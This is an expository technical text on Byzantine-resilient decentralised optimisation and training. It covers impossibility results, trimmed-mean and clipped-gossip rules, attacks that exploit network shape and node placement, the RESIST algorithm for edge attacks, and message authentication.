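Honest nodes might notice a neighbour whose value never changes. They cannot notice one that follows the algorithm correctly with a false cost function.

Suppose three honest nodes have the costs x², (x − 1)² and (x − 2)², and the adversary wants them to converge to 10. The Byzantine node behaves as if its cost were (x − 37)². The mean of 0, 1, 2 and 37 is 10, so the nodes converge to 10. The Byzantine node's messages are exactly what an honest node with that cost would have sent.

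Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that a Byzantine node can skew the result of any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when all nodes are honest, if the nodes' costs can be any convex functions with bounded slopes. Such an algorithm must let an honest node with unusual data fully influence the result, so it gives a Byzantine node the same influence. The problem disappears if all costs are known to be minimised at the same point, because each node can then find that point alone.

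An algorithm that gives up exactness when everyone is honest still cannot find the exact honest optimum under attack. Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, prove this for complete networks, where nodes can use Byzantine broadcast to rule out equivocation. For four nodes, their proof amounts to the following example:

| Node | Cost | If node 4 is Byzantine | If node 1 is Byzantine |
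|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x + 1)² | honest | Byzantine |
| 2 | x² | honest | honest |
| 3 | x² | honest | honest |
| 4 | (x − 1)² | Byzantine | honest |
| Honest optimum | | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The Byzantine node follows the algorithm in both cases, so nodes 2 and 3 receive the same messages and must give the same answer. Any answer is at least 1/3 away from the optimum in one of the cases. Honest outliers cause the same problem when there is a server. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the impossibility holds for vectors as well as single numbers.

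### Optimising a weighted average instead

Su and Vaidya therefore aim for a weaker target. The honest nodes must agree on a minimum of

α₁f₁(x) + α₂f₂(x) + …,

where the sum covers only honest nodes and the weights αᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Ideally all the weights would be equal. But if there are h honest nodes and the algorithm must tolerate f Byzantine ones, no algorithm can guarantee that more than h − f of the weights are above zero.

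In the four-node example, 0 is the only answer within the range of the honest minima in both cases. If node 4 is Byzantine, the honest costs have slopes of 2, 0 and 0 at 0, so 0 can minimise their weighted average only if node 1 has zero weight, which means that an honest node's data do not affect the result.

Su and Vaidya give algorithms that reach this limit when n > 3f. In one, all nodes start from an agreed value and broadcast their gradients reliably in each round. Every node drops the f largest and f smallest gradients, then takes a step using the midpoint between the largest and smallest that remain. At least h − f honest nodes get a weight of 1/(2(h − f)) or more. If three of ten nodes are Byzantine, at least four of the seven honest nodes have a weight of at least 1/8, but the other three may have none.

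A less resource-intensive method needs no gradients. The nodes exchange the locations of their minima, take medians and then run an agreement algorithm on the results. In the same example, this method guarantees a substantial weight for only two honest nodes.

### Staying within the honest range

Broadcasting every gradient reliably takes a lot of communication, and many networks are not complete. Sundaram and Gharesifard instead add a gradient step to W-MSR, the trimming rule of LeBlanc and colleagues. They prove that the robustness conditions that suffice for agreement alone also ensure that the honest nodes agree on a value between the smallest and largest minimisers of the honest nodes' objectives.

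Trimming ensures that no honest node uses a value above the highest honest value. If all honest nodes' values are above the largest minimiser of any honest node's local function, every honest gradient step lowers these values. The step sizes shrink to zero but their sum is infinite, so the values eventually return to the range between the smallest and largest honest minimisers. The same argument applies when the values are below this range.

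The nodes may never settle on a fixed value within that range. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with a complete network of five nodes. Three honest nodes have the cost x², a fourth honest node has (x − 9)², and the fifth node is Byzantine. The honest optimum is 2.25. At first the Byzantine node sends the same value as the three, which discard the fourth node's value as too high, and all the honest nodes drift towards 0. The Byzantine node then switches to a value above the fourth node's. The three now discard the Byzantine value and use the fourth node's, so all the honest nodes drift upwards. By repeating this, the Byzantine node keeps the honest nodes moving back and forth together forever.

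An answer within the range can also be far from the optimum. Sundaram and Gharesifard consider 30 fully connected nodes and ten outer nodes, each linked to three of the 30, with no two sharing a neighbour. Each of the 30 has the cost function x², and each outer node has (x − b)². If all 40 are honest, the optimum is b/4. Each of the 30 has only one outer neighbour, so a limit of one Byzantine neighbour per honest node allows all ten outer nodes to be Byzantine. The honest range would then contain only 0. Any algorithm that always stays within the range must therefore answer 0 in both cases, which ignores a quarter of the data when everyone is honest. In a complete network of 40 nodes with the same limit, this argument gives an error of only b/40.

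*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) calls this loss of optimality the price of resilience. Sundaram and Gharesifard's result gives the size of the loss for a particular network, but finding the largest set of Byzantine nodes that such a limit allows is NP-hard.

### Trimming each coordinate

A model has many parameters, and the simplest extension is to trim each one separately. In *BRIDGE* (2019), each node trims its neighbours' parameter vectors this way, averages the remaining values with its own and takes a gradient step. The nodes reach agreement, and their common model converges to the best one for the data distribution as the amount of data grows. Yang and colleagues reported in 2019 that the trimmed mean was the only such rule researchers had used in networks without a server, although several existed for training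 with one.

*On the Geometric Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization Algorithms* (2023) generalises BRIDGE into a framework called RedGraf, in which nodes may also exchange and filter an auxiliary vector. With a fixed step size, the nodes' distance to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per round until they reach a neighbourhood of it. Fang, Dixit and colleagues use RedGraf's version of the trimmed mean as the baseline for their own algorithm, which addresses edge attacks.

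Trimming keeps every coordinate within the honest range, but the resulting vector may not be a weighted average of the honest vectors. If three honest vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), removing the largest and smallest values in each coordinate gives (0, 0, 0). The coordinates of any weighted average of the three vectors add up to 1, so (0, 0, 0) cannot be such an average.

Requiring a true mixture would be impractical. Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2014 result that iterative algorithms need at least (d + 2)f + 1 nodes to guarantee one in d dimensions with f Byzantine nodes. A model with a million parameters and one Byzantine node would need at least 1,000,003 nodes. Gaucher and colleagues therefore require only that communication bring the honest nodes closer, on average, to the mean of their starting vectors.

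### Clipping the difference on each edge

Gaucher and colleagues also object to robustly averaging the neighbours' parameters. In a sparse network each node hears from only a few others, so if the nodes' data differ, the result is a biased estimate of the overall mean. Their method starts from gossip, in which each node moves towards its neighbours in proportion to the differences between them:

new xᵢ = xᵢ − s · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ).

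Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, and s is a communication step size. If i moves towards j, then j moves towards i by the same amount, so the overall mean does not change. Robust gossip replaces the sum with a robust function F of the same weighted differences:

new xᵢ = xᵢ − s · F(wᵢⱼ, xᵢ − xⱼ for every neighbour j).

One choice of F drops the b largest differences and adds up the rest. Another, called CS₊, keeps all the differences but shortens any that are longer than the 2b-th largest. (Here every link has weight 1, and b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that an honest node may have.)

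Suppose a node in a complete network of six holds 0. Its four honest neighbours send 1, −2, 3 and 2, and its fifth neighbour is Byzantine. With s = 0.1, the honest messages alone would move the node to 0.4.

| Byzantine neighbour sends | Plain gossip | Dropping the largest difference | CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| −2.9 | 0.11 | −0.19 | 0.10 |

Dropping works perfectly against the crude attack, but against the subtler one it removes the honest node's 3 and keeps the false −2.9, so the node moves the wrong way. CS₊ only shortens the 3 to 2.9, so the honest node keeps most of its influence.

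*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) already used clipping, and Gaucher and colleagues show that its method, ClippedGossip, is a special case of robust gossip. The guarantee for ClippedGossip assumes a clipping threshold that a node could calculate only if it knew which neighbours were honest. The experiments used a threshold that did not require this knowledge, but no theory supported it. CS₊ has a guarantee and requires knowing only b.

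Clipping limits how far the message on each edge can move its receiver. But the adversary in this theory is still a set of nodes, so messages between honest nodes arrive intact and the target excludes the Byzantine nodes' data.

### How many Byzantine neighbours can a network tolerate?

The answer depends on how well the honest nodes are connected to each other. Gaucher and colleagues measure this with the algebraic connectivity, μ₂. Take the network that remains after removing the Byzantine nodes, and write down its Laplacian matrix, which has each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of linked nodes and 0 elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0, and μ₂ is the next smallest. Equivalently, μ₂ is the smallest possible value of

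(sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links) / (sum of (xᵢ − x̄)² over all nodes),

where the xᵢ are numbers that are not all equal and x̄ is their mean. It is small if two large groups of nodes can hold different values while few links join them.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee for all networks with a given μ₂ and b unless

2b < μ₂.

The condition for robust gossip is 2ρb < μ₂, where ρ measures the quality of the rule F, much as κ does for a server's rule. CS₊ has ρ = 2, so it needs 4b < μ₂. The dropping rule has been proven to satisfy only ρ = 4, which requires 8b < μ₂.

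A complete network of h honest nodes has μ₂ = h, so the general limit becomes h > 2b, the familiar requirement that fewer than a third of all nodes be Byzantine. CS₊ tolerates just under a fifth. With 100 honest nodes, the CS₊ guarantee covers 24 Byzantine ones, while the condition in a 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues, 8b√h ≤ μ₂, allows only one.

In the "Two Worlds" network that Gaucher and colleagues use in their experiments, 26 honest nodes form two groups of 13. Each node has links to all 12 other nodes in its group and to eight nodes in the second group. The table compares this network with a complete one and a ring of the same size.

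| 26 honest nodes | μ₂ | Largest b under the general limit | Largest b for CS₊ | Largest b for dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 26 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Two Worlds | 16 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ring | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two Worlds has only a fifth fewer links than the complete network, but its limit is 7 instead of 12. The two-camps argument explains why. Suppose one group holds 0 and the other holds 1. A node holding 0 receives 1 from eight honest neighbours. If it also has eight Byzantine neighbours that send −1, it cannot distinguish the honest eight from the Byzantine eight, so it cannot safely move in either direction.

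The ring's limit rules out a guarantee based only on μ₂ and b. Some algorithms may still work on some rings with a Byzantine node, and a condition that used more detail about the network might allow more Byzantine nodes. Gaucher and colleagues leave open how μ₂ relates to the robustness conditions for approximate agreement, and whether a practical rule can reach ρ = 1, which would match the general limit. Clipping can reach ρ = 1 if the nodes know which neighbours are honest.

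Meeting the condition doesn't remove all error. One round of robust gossip brings the honest nodes closer to their original mean on average, but repeated rounds can move the mean itself. In training, this leaves an error floor, as with a server. If the nodes gossip several times between gradient steps, the floor is of order

δG²/(γ(1 − δ)),

where G measures how much the honest nodes' gradients differ, δ = 2ρb/μ₂, and γ is μ₂ divided by the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue. The floor therefore rises as the network becomes less well connected.

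### Attacks that use the network's shape

The ClippedGossip paper introduced an attack called Dissensus, designed to stop honest nodes from agreeing. Byzantine neighbours push each node away from its honest neighbours, cancelling the progress gossip would make. If a node holds 0 and its two honest neighbours hold 1, a Byzantine neighbour sends −2, and under plain gossip the node stays at 0. With CS₊ and b = 1, the node shortens the −2 to −1, so it still moves half as far as it should. Dissensus has no effect on a server that averages all the vectors, because the pushes on different nodes add up to zero.

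Gaucher and colleagues point out that Dissensus maximises disagreement only in the next round. Their own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, targets the kind of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly, which is described by the eigenvector of μ₂. This vector gives each node a number, and the signs of the numbers usually split the network into two sides where its connections are weakest. The Byzantine nodes push these sides apart because their influence lasts longest there. In Two Worlds, the two sides are the two groups.

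Both attacks require equivocation, because the Byzantine nodes push different neighbours in different directions. The attacker must also know the honest nodes' models and, for Spectral Heterogeneity, the layout of the honest network.

In the main experiment, 26 honest nodes, connected as the Two Worlds network, trained a small neural network on MNIST for 300 steps. Each had between one and eleven Byzantine neighbours. Against three of the four defences (ClippedGossip, the dropping rule and an older method called IOS), Spectral Heterogeneity did more damage than Dissensus or the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The fourth, CS₊, was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that their theory ranks the methods' breakdown points correctly, and that some methods fail before the general limit.

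Further tests used random networks of 20 honest nodes, each with four Byzantine neighbours, and CIFAR-10 with 16 honest nodes. On CIFAR-10, the two network-based attacks could affect the training loss without a corresponding effect on test accuracy. The training experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful. The averaging tests, in which nodes only had to find the mean of their starting vectors, used six seeds.

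### Where the Byzantine nodes sit

How much damage Byzantine nodes can do depends on their position in the network as well as their number. In Sundaram and Gharesifard's network of 40 nodes, an algorithm that allows one Byzantine neighbour per honest node can tolerate all ten outer nodes being Byzantine. It has no guarantee if two of the 30 inner nodes are Byzantine, because every other inner node then has two Byzantine neighbours.

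*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka et al., 2025) studies which nodes an attacker should choose. Choosing the most central nodes can waste effort, because they are often close together and influence the same neighbours. The paper's strategy spreads the attackers out, and an extended version also moves some of them towards more central positions. The extended version usually did the most damage, typically 14.5% to 46.2% more than the alternatives.

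*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) calculates the influence of a set of nodes directly. Let W be the matrix of gossip weights. The entry of Wᵗ in row i and column k is the share of node k's value that reaches node i after t rounds. The score adds up these shares from all Byzantine nodes over the training run and averages the total over the honest nodes. For three nodes in a line, with a weight of 1/3 on each link, a Byzantine node in the middle scores 0.67 after two rounds, while one at the end scores 0.39. Gabrielli and Tolomei search for a good placement by adding nodes one at a time, then swapping single nodes until no swap raises the score.

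They tested this on six kinds of network with 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, training on MNIST with plain averaging for 30 rounds. When the Byzantine nodes added a large fixed vector to their models, random placement reduced accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the network, and optimised placement reduced it by about 21 on all six. Placement mattered more for a backdoor attack. The table gives the percentage of marked images that honest nodes' models misclassified as the attacker intended.

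| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Spread out | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of small groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (groups with more links between them) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free (a few highly connected nodes) | 19.7 | 49.6 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Random communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core and periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Random points linked to nearby points | 32.3 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

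The optimised placement clearly beat random placement on the last four networks. Its advantage over choosing the nodes with the most neighbours is less certain, because with only five runs per network, the confidence intervals overlap on every network except the last.

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested a defence called BALANCE, in which each node accepts only models that are close enough to its own. They used two networks of 20 nodes from the original BALANCE evaluation, with four Byzantine nodes in each. With the Byzantine nodes in their original positions, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random network and 16.0% on a ring. When they changed only which four nodes were Byzantine, it succeeded 99.8% of the time on the random network and 82.4% on the ring.

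These attacks assume that the adversary knows the network and can compromise any nodes, which may be unrealistic. Some placements may also exceed the number of Byzantine neighbours that a defence is designed to tolerate. A guarantee for at most b Byzantine neighbours per honest node covers every placement within that limit, provided the remaining honest network is well enough connected. An experiment with one arbitrary placement doesn't show that a defence works for the others, and Gabrielli and Tolomei found that earlier papers placed the Byzantine nodes at random, by hand or last in the numbering.

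## What can peer-to-peer training guarantee when only the edges are attacked?

Under an edge attack, peer-to-peer training should still give every node a good model and use every node's data. But an adversary that hides one node's data can make the exact answer impossible to find. Fang, Dixit and colleagues analyse how close the nodes can get to that answer. They call an edge attack a man-in-the-middle attack, the usual name in communications security. They know of no earlier study of such attacks in learning without a server, although others had studied them in clock synchronisation and sensor networks.

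### Several rounds of trimming, then one gradient step

Their algorithm, RESIST, allows for up to b corrupted incoming edges at each node, which can change every round. The nodes need to know b, but not the network's layout or which edges are under attack. They also share a step size h and a whole number J greater than 1, and repeat the following cycle:

1. Every node exchanges models with its neighbours and takes a trimmed mean of each parameter, always keeping its own value.
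2. After J − 1 such exchanges, it takes one gradient step on its own data, w − h · ∇fⱼ(w), without communicating.

With J = 2, the nodes take a gradient step after every exchange, as in BRIDGE. A larger J brings their models closer together before each step. It also saves computation, since over 1,000 exchanges each node computes 1,000 gradients if J = 2 but only 100 if J = 11. It doesn't save communication, because the nodes send a full copy of the model along every edge in each exchange.

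An edge adversary cannot interfere with the gradient step. *Secure Distributed Optimization Under Gradient Attacks* (2022) studies the opposite case, in which the adversary manipulates the data or cost functions nodes use to compute their gradients.

### Why trimming gives nodes unequal weight

Fang, Dixit and colleagues give an example of one exchange among five nodes, with b = 1. Nodes A to E hold the values 7, 5, 4, 2 and 2 for one parameter. The adversary changes B's message to A from 5 to 3, and C's message to E from 4 to 6.

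Node A receives 3, 4, 2 and 2. It discards the 4 and one of the 2s, then averages 3 and 2 with its own 7 to get 4. The false 3 survives, but it lies halfway between the genuine 4 from C and the genuine 2 from D. We can therefore write A's new value as a weighted average of genuine values, as in the conversion of node attacks into edge attacks. Fang, Dixit and colleagues do this for every node:

| Node | New value | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weight on D | Weight on E |
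|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| B | 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 3.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| E | 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.87 |

Each node's weights add up to 1, but the column totals do not all equal 1, so A has more influence than E and the mean of the five values moves from 4 to 4.1. Ordinary decentralised training avoids this by choosing weights that make the column totals 1 as well. If the nodes kept using the weights in the table, they would converge to an average in which D counted for 24% and E for 16%, instead of 20% each.

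RESIST therefore tends to minimise a reweighted cost,

c₁f₁(x) + … + c_M f_M(x),

where M is the number of nodes and the weights cⱼ add up to 1 but need not be equal. Even this is a simplification. The weights depend on the values that the nodes send and on the attack, so they can change between rounds and differ from one parameter to another. There may be no single weighted cost that describes the whole run.

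### Filtered graphs

The nodes can agree only if information still spreads after the attack and the trimming. A filtered graph is the network that remains after removing exactly 2b incoming edges at every node. A network usually has many filtered graphs, because each node can lose any 2b of its incoming edges.

The paper's Assumption 3.3 requires that at least two nodes still have a directed path to every other node, whichever 2b incoming edges each node loses. The graph left after these edges are removed is called a filtered graph. Nodes that can reach all others in it are source nodes, and together they form its source component.

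The five-node network in the example fails this test. Node B has incoming edges from A, C and D, and D has them from A, B and E. If each loses two of these edges, B and D may receive messages only from each other. In the same way, C and E may receive messages only from each other. Neither pair can then reach the other. The example is still valid for a single exchange, but the network does not satisfy the assumption behind the convergence theorems.

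A complete network satisfies the assumption if and only if it has at least 4b + 1 nodes, which is also the threshold for approximate agreement under this budget. With only 4b nodes, removing 2b incoming edges at every node can disconnect one half of the network from the other.

### What the theorems guarantee

Fang, Dixit and colleagues prove guarantees for three classes of cost function. For all three, they assume that gradients change at a limited rate, the network satisfies Assumption 3.3 and J is large enough. F is the average cost over all M nodes, and C₀ measures the largest gap during the run between F's gradient and the gradient that results from the unequal weights.

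The strongest results are for strongly convex costs, which curve upwards at least as steeply as μx²/2 for some μ > 0. The distance between the nodes' weighted average model and the minimum of F shrinks by a factor of about 1 − μh per gradient step, towards a floor of C₀/μ plus terms proportional to h. The disagreement between nodes also falls to a level proportional to h. Reducing the step size h shrinks these terms but slows training, and it does not remove C₀/μ. If all nodes have the same cost function, the weights make no difference, and the nodes converge exactly to the minimum.

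The second class needs only the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(x) − F\*),

where F\* is the lowest possible cost. The gradient can then be zero only at a global minimum, but F does not have to be convex or have a single minimum. For example, F(x, y) = x²/2 satisfies the condition with μ = 1, although every point with x = 0 is a minimum. For such costs, F falls geometrically to within a distance of order C₀ + h of F\*.

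For other smooth nonconvex costs, the theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small. If the step size shrinks slightly faster than 1/√s, where s counts gradient steps, the smallest squared gradient found in S steps falls at a rate close to 1/√S, down to a floor proportional to C₀. A small gradient may mean that the nodes have found a good model, but the theorem does not rule out that they are near a saddle point.

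### An error without an attack

Trimming can cause the error C₀ even when the adversary does nothing. In the earlier example, ten nodes have costs ½(x − aᵢ)², where a₁ = 10, the other nine values are 0 and the right answer is 1. Suppose the nodes form a complete network, all start at 0 and run RESIST with b = 1.

After its first gradient step, node 1 has a positive value, but every other node discards it as the largest value received. The other nodes stay at 0 forever, which is 1 away from the right answer. Node 1 has no weight in the final agreement, so C₀ = 1. Since μ is also 1, the floor C₀/μ equals the actual error. The two-case argument for this example showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ½, so RESIST's error is twice that bound.

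Node 1's value shows the effect of the terms in h. With h = 0.1 and J = 2, it eventually alternates between 0.14 after each exchange and 1.13 after each gradient step. With h = 0.01, these values are about 0.014 and 0.11. A smaller step therefore brings node 1 closer to the other nodes, but they remain at the wrong answer.

For general costs, the bound on the floor is much looser. Fang, Dixit and colleagues bound C₀, together with a term for the distances between the nodes' separate minima, by

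(2d(M − 1) + M/μ) · (largest difference between two nodes' gradients),

where d is the number of parameters. A linear classifier for MNIST has at least 7,840 parameters, so with 50 nodes the first term alone multiplies the difference by about 768,000. The bound shows that the floor disappears as the nodes' costs become alike, but it is useless as an estimate of the error.

### How large must J be?

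The requirement on J creates an even bigger gap between the theorems and practice. With ten fully connected nodes and b = 1, each node can lose two of its nine incoming edges in 36 ways. The number of filtered graphs, τ, is therefore 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. J must exceed τM, so the nodes would need more than about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ exchanges before a single gradient step.

That is only the smaller part of the requirement. The full condition is

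J > τM · ln(2M^(3/2)(√M + 1)) / ln(1/(1 − β^(τM))) + τM + 2,

where β = 1/(4b(M − 2b + 1)). Here β is 1/36, and raising it to the power τM gives a number so small that J would need about 57 quadrillion digits.

The experiments used values of J between 2 and 51. A typical network had 50 nodes and half of all possible edges, which gives more than 10¹²⁰ filtered graphs even for b = 1. The theorems therefore cover none of the experiments. Fang, Dixit and colleagues call the theorems' requirement on J conservative and recommend choosing J by trial.

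The huge number comes from the method of proof. Among τM consecutive exchanges, at least one filtered graph must occur M times, and the proof uses only the progress guaranteed by this repetition. A direct argument gives a much better rate for the network of ten nodes. Let v be the fifth-lowest value before an exchange. Each node averages eight values. The adversary can replace one value at or below v, and trimming can remove another, but at least three of the eight are still at or below v. At least three are also at or above it. Each exchange therefore shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest values to at most ⅝ of its former size, whichever edges the adversary chooses.

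Twelve exchanges shrink the gap by a factor of more than 280. The condition on J is meant to ensure a factor of about 263, so J = 13 is probably enough in this network, although confirming this would require reworking the convergence proof. The algorithm may well have good guarantees at practical values of J, but the published theorems do not establish them.

### How much does collaboration help?

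More data can lower the error floor if every node draws its data from the same distribution. The nodes' cost functions then become more alike as the number of samples per node, N, grows. Fang, Dixit and colleagues prove that the statistical part of the error is of order

√(c₁² + … + c_M²) / √N,

ignoring other constants and logarithmic factors. With equal weights this is 1/√(MN), the rate for a single machine that holds all the data. If one node has all the weight, it is 1/√N, the rate for a node that trains alone. With 50 nodes and 1,200 images each, these are about 0.004 and 0.029.

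Moderately unequal weights do little harm. In the five-node example, the squares of the long-run weights add up to 0.204, compared with 0.2 for equal weights. But the theorem guarantees only that this sum lies between 1/M and 1. In the worst case, the rate is no better than if each node trained alone, and an edge attack could not disrupt nodes that train alone.

As N grows, the error floor changes differently for each of the three classes of cost function. For strongly convex costs, the nodes converge to the best model for the whole distribution. Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with a fixed step size, the bound keeps a term proportional to h no matter how much data there is. For other nonconvex costs with a shrinking step size, the smallest gradient tends to zero.

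These results depend on all nodes sampling from the same distribution. If the distributions differed, proving a theorem would first require specifying which average of them the model should fit, and Fang, Dixit and colleagues leave that to future work. The results therefore don't cover the case where a node may have most to gain from the others, because they hold kinds of data that it lacks.

The proofs also assume that the models stay within a bounded region throughout training. Trimming keeps each exchange within the range of genuine values, but the gradient steps might carry the models outside the region. The paper constructs a case in which the assumption holds, but in it the model has a single parameter and the attack can only slow the mixing of information in a particular way. Pulling the models back into a fixed region after each gradient step would enforce the assumption, but the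 theorems do not cover that version of the algorithm.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Fang, Dixit and colleagues tested RESIST on random networks, usually with 50 nodes and half of all possible links. They trained a linear classifier on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The baseline was decentralised gradient descent with several rounds of plain averaging before each gradient step.

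| | MNIST, J = 11 | CIFAR-10, J = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 88.16% | 59.24% |
| Plain averaging, one attacked link | accuracy falls sharply | fails to converge |
| Accuracy RESIST loses with four attacked links | about 0.7 points | about 0.6 points |

One bad link can ruin plain averaging in much the same way as one node that never changes its value.

RESIST's small losses are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the attacks were far weaker than the theory allows. The theory lets the adversary attack b links at every node, but the experiments allowed only b in the whole network. With b = 4, the adversary could have corrupted 200 of the network's about 1,225 directed edges in every round, but it attacked only four. It picked these links at random at the start and kept them for the whole run, so most nodes never received a false message, and the experiments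 did not test attacks that move between links.

The false messages were simple too. On MNIST, the adversary replaced each model with random numbers between −1 and 0. On CIFAR-10, it also tried reversing the models' signs, sending zeros, and imitating models trained on shuffled labels. Final accuracy differed by up to about 6 points between these attacks, and reversed signs and zeros tended to do more damage than random numbers. No attack used the honest models to keep the false ones within their spread, as *A Little Is Enough* does, or exploited weak points in the network, as Spectral Heterogeneity does.

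Experiments on MNIST with one attacked link compared J values of 2, 6, 11, 21 and 51. Larger values could lower the training loss faster per exchange, even though they used fewer gradients. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved as J rose from 2 to 6. Training was slower with J = 9 but still ended with higher accuracy than with J = 2. Larger networks needed a larger J. On MNIST with 100 nodes and ten attacked links, accuracy began to oscillate after about 7,000 exchanges when J was 11, and setting J to 21 made training stable again. These comparisons count exchanges, not running time.

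Replacing trimming with the median, Krum or Bulyan worked about as well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the median was again comparable to trimming, but Krum was noticeably less accurate.

The most demanding MNIST test gave each node images of only one digit, with five nodes per digit. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point with two attacked links and by about 3 with four. DRSA, a method designed for Byzantine nodes, lost about as much accuracy. Both methods lost less when each node had images of two digits.

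Fang, Dixit and colleagues contrast this with the loss of about 8 points that Byzantine nodes caused for BRIDGE when the data were similarly divided. They attribute the difference to Byzantine nodes' ability to corrupt the data as well as the messages. Keeping the nodes honest does have this advantage, but the comparison is uneven because a single Byzantine node in a network like this one would control about 25 outgoing edges, whereas only four links were attacked here.

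### Relying on trusted links

Other methods for handling edge attacks rely on different assumptions. *Zeroth-order Algorithms for Distributed Online Optimization against Byzantine Edge Attacks* (Liu, Tang and Mei, 2025) describes two earlier filtering methods that make the nodes agree within a range set by their separate minima. One assumes a limit on the number of altered messages each node receives, and the other uses designated trusted sources. Other methods get close to the optimum but assume that the false data are bounded.

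Liu and colleagues themselves study costs that change in every round, as when sensors track a moving target. Each node must choose its x before it learns its current cost function. It cannot compute gradients, so it estimates them by comparing the cost at nearby points. They measure a node's performance by its dynamic regret,

(F₁(x₁) − F₁\*) + … + (F_T(x_T) − F_T\*),

where Fₜ is the sum of all nodes' costs in round t and Fₜ\* is its minimum. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess cost per round tends to zero. They prove that this happens with suitable parameters if the minimum does not move too much.

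Unlike RESIST, their method has no error floor from unequal weights. It can achieve this because each node knows that some of its incoming edges are safe:

| | RESIST | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Edges under attack | at most b incoming edges per node | any edges that are not trusted |
| Can the attack move? | yes | yes |
| What must connect the nodes? | every filtered graph | trusted edges, over any fixed number of consecutive rounds |
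| Extra requirement | models stay bounded | protected channels from receivers back to trusted senders |
| Cost functions | fixed | change every round |

A node accepts an untrusted message only if every coordinate lies within the range of its trusted messages, which include its own value. It then replaces the accepted message with the nearest mixture of the trusted ones, so only genuine models enter its average.

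The nodes use the protected channels to correct the unequal weights. Each receiver tells its trusted senders how much weight it gave them, and each sender scales these weights so that they add up to 1. In the five-node example, this would reduce A's total from 1.13 to 1 and raise E's from 0.87 to 1. The nodes also track a number zᵢ, which measures how much influence node i's current value has on the agreement. To make every node's loss count equally, node i divides its gradient step by zᵢ, so a node with half the influence takes a step twice as long.

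This does not contradict the impossibility of finding the exact average when an adversary can hide one node's data, because the trusted edges ensure that every node's information eventually reaches all the others. RESIST cannot make the same correction, because an adversary could alter the reports about the weights.

The guarantee depends mostly on the trusted edges, because the nodes could ignore every other edge and run an ordinary algorithm on the trusted ones, where there is no attack. For these edges, Liu and colleagues suggest physically isolated links with controlled access, which may suit a power grid or another managed network. Their guarantee is stronger than RESIST's, but it applies only where operators have already secured enough links to connect all the nodes.

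## Does authenticating messages remove edge attacks?

Liu and colleagues' method needs trusted edges, which operators might have to secure physically. Cryptographic authentication can give ordinary links much of the same protection by letting a receiver reject forged or altered messages, but an attacker who controls a link can still block genuine ones.

### Tags and signatures

With a message authentication code, two nodes share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and sends both the message and the tag. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the tags differ. Because the receiver could have made the tag itself, the tag can't prove to a third node that the sender wrote the message. This matters when nodes pass messages on. A digital signature solves this problem because it is made with a private key that only the sender holds,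 and any node with the matching public key can check it.

Random malfunctions require much weaker protection than attackers do. Lamport and colleagues suggest signing a message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a power of two. With 16 as the power of two and 3 as the secret number, the signature on 5 is 15. The receiver checks this by multiplying 15 by 11 to get 165, which leaves the original 5 as the remainder after division by 16. With a much larger power of two, a broken processor would almost never produce a valid signature by chance. But an attacker who knows the 11 can easily work out the 3, so protection against attackers needs real cryptography.

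### What is left of an edge attack

Suppose every message names its sender, receiver and round, and carries a tag that covers all of this. The keys are safe, and the adversary lacks the computing power to forge a tag. In round 7, it attacks the edge from A to B:

| The adversary | What B notices | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| alters A's message | the tag doesn't match | B discards it, so A's message is missing |
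| inserts its own message | there is no valid tag | B discards it and loses nothing |
| replays A's message from round 3 | the round number is wrong | B discards it and loses nothing |
| delays A's message past the deadline | nothing arrives in time | A's message is missing |
| deletes A's message | nothing arrives | A's message is missing |

In Santoro and Widmayer's terms, authentication turns corruptions into omissions and makes additions harmless. The adversary can then only drop or delay messages, so the thresholds for omissions apply instead of those for arbitrary faults. For exact agreement, the number of faults that a network tolerates per round rises from ⌈c/2⌉ − 1 to c − 1, where c is its edge-connectivity. A ring, which has c = 2, can then tolerate one fault per round instead of none.

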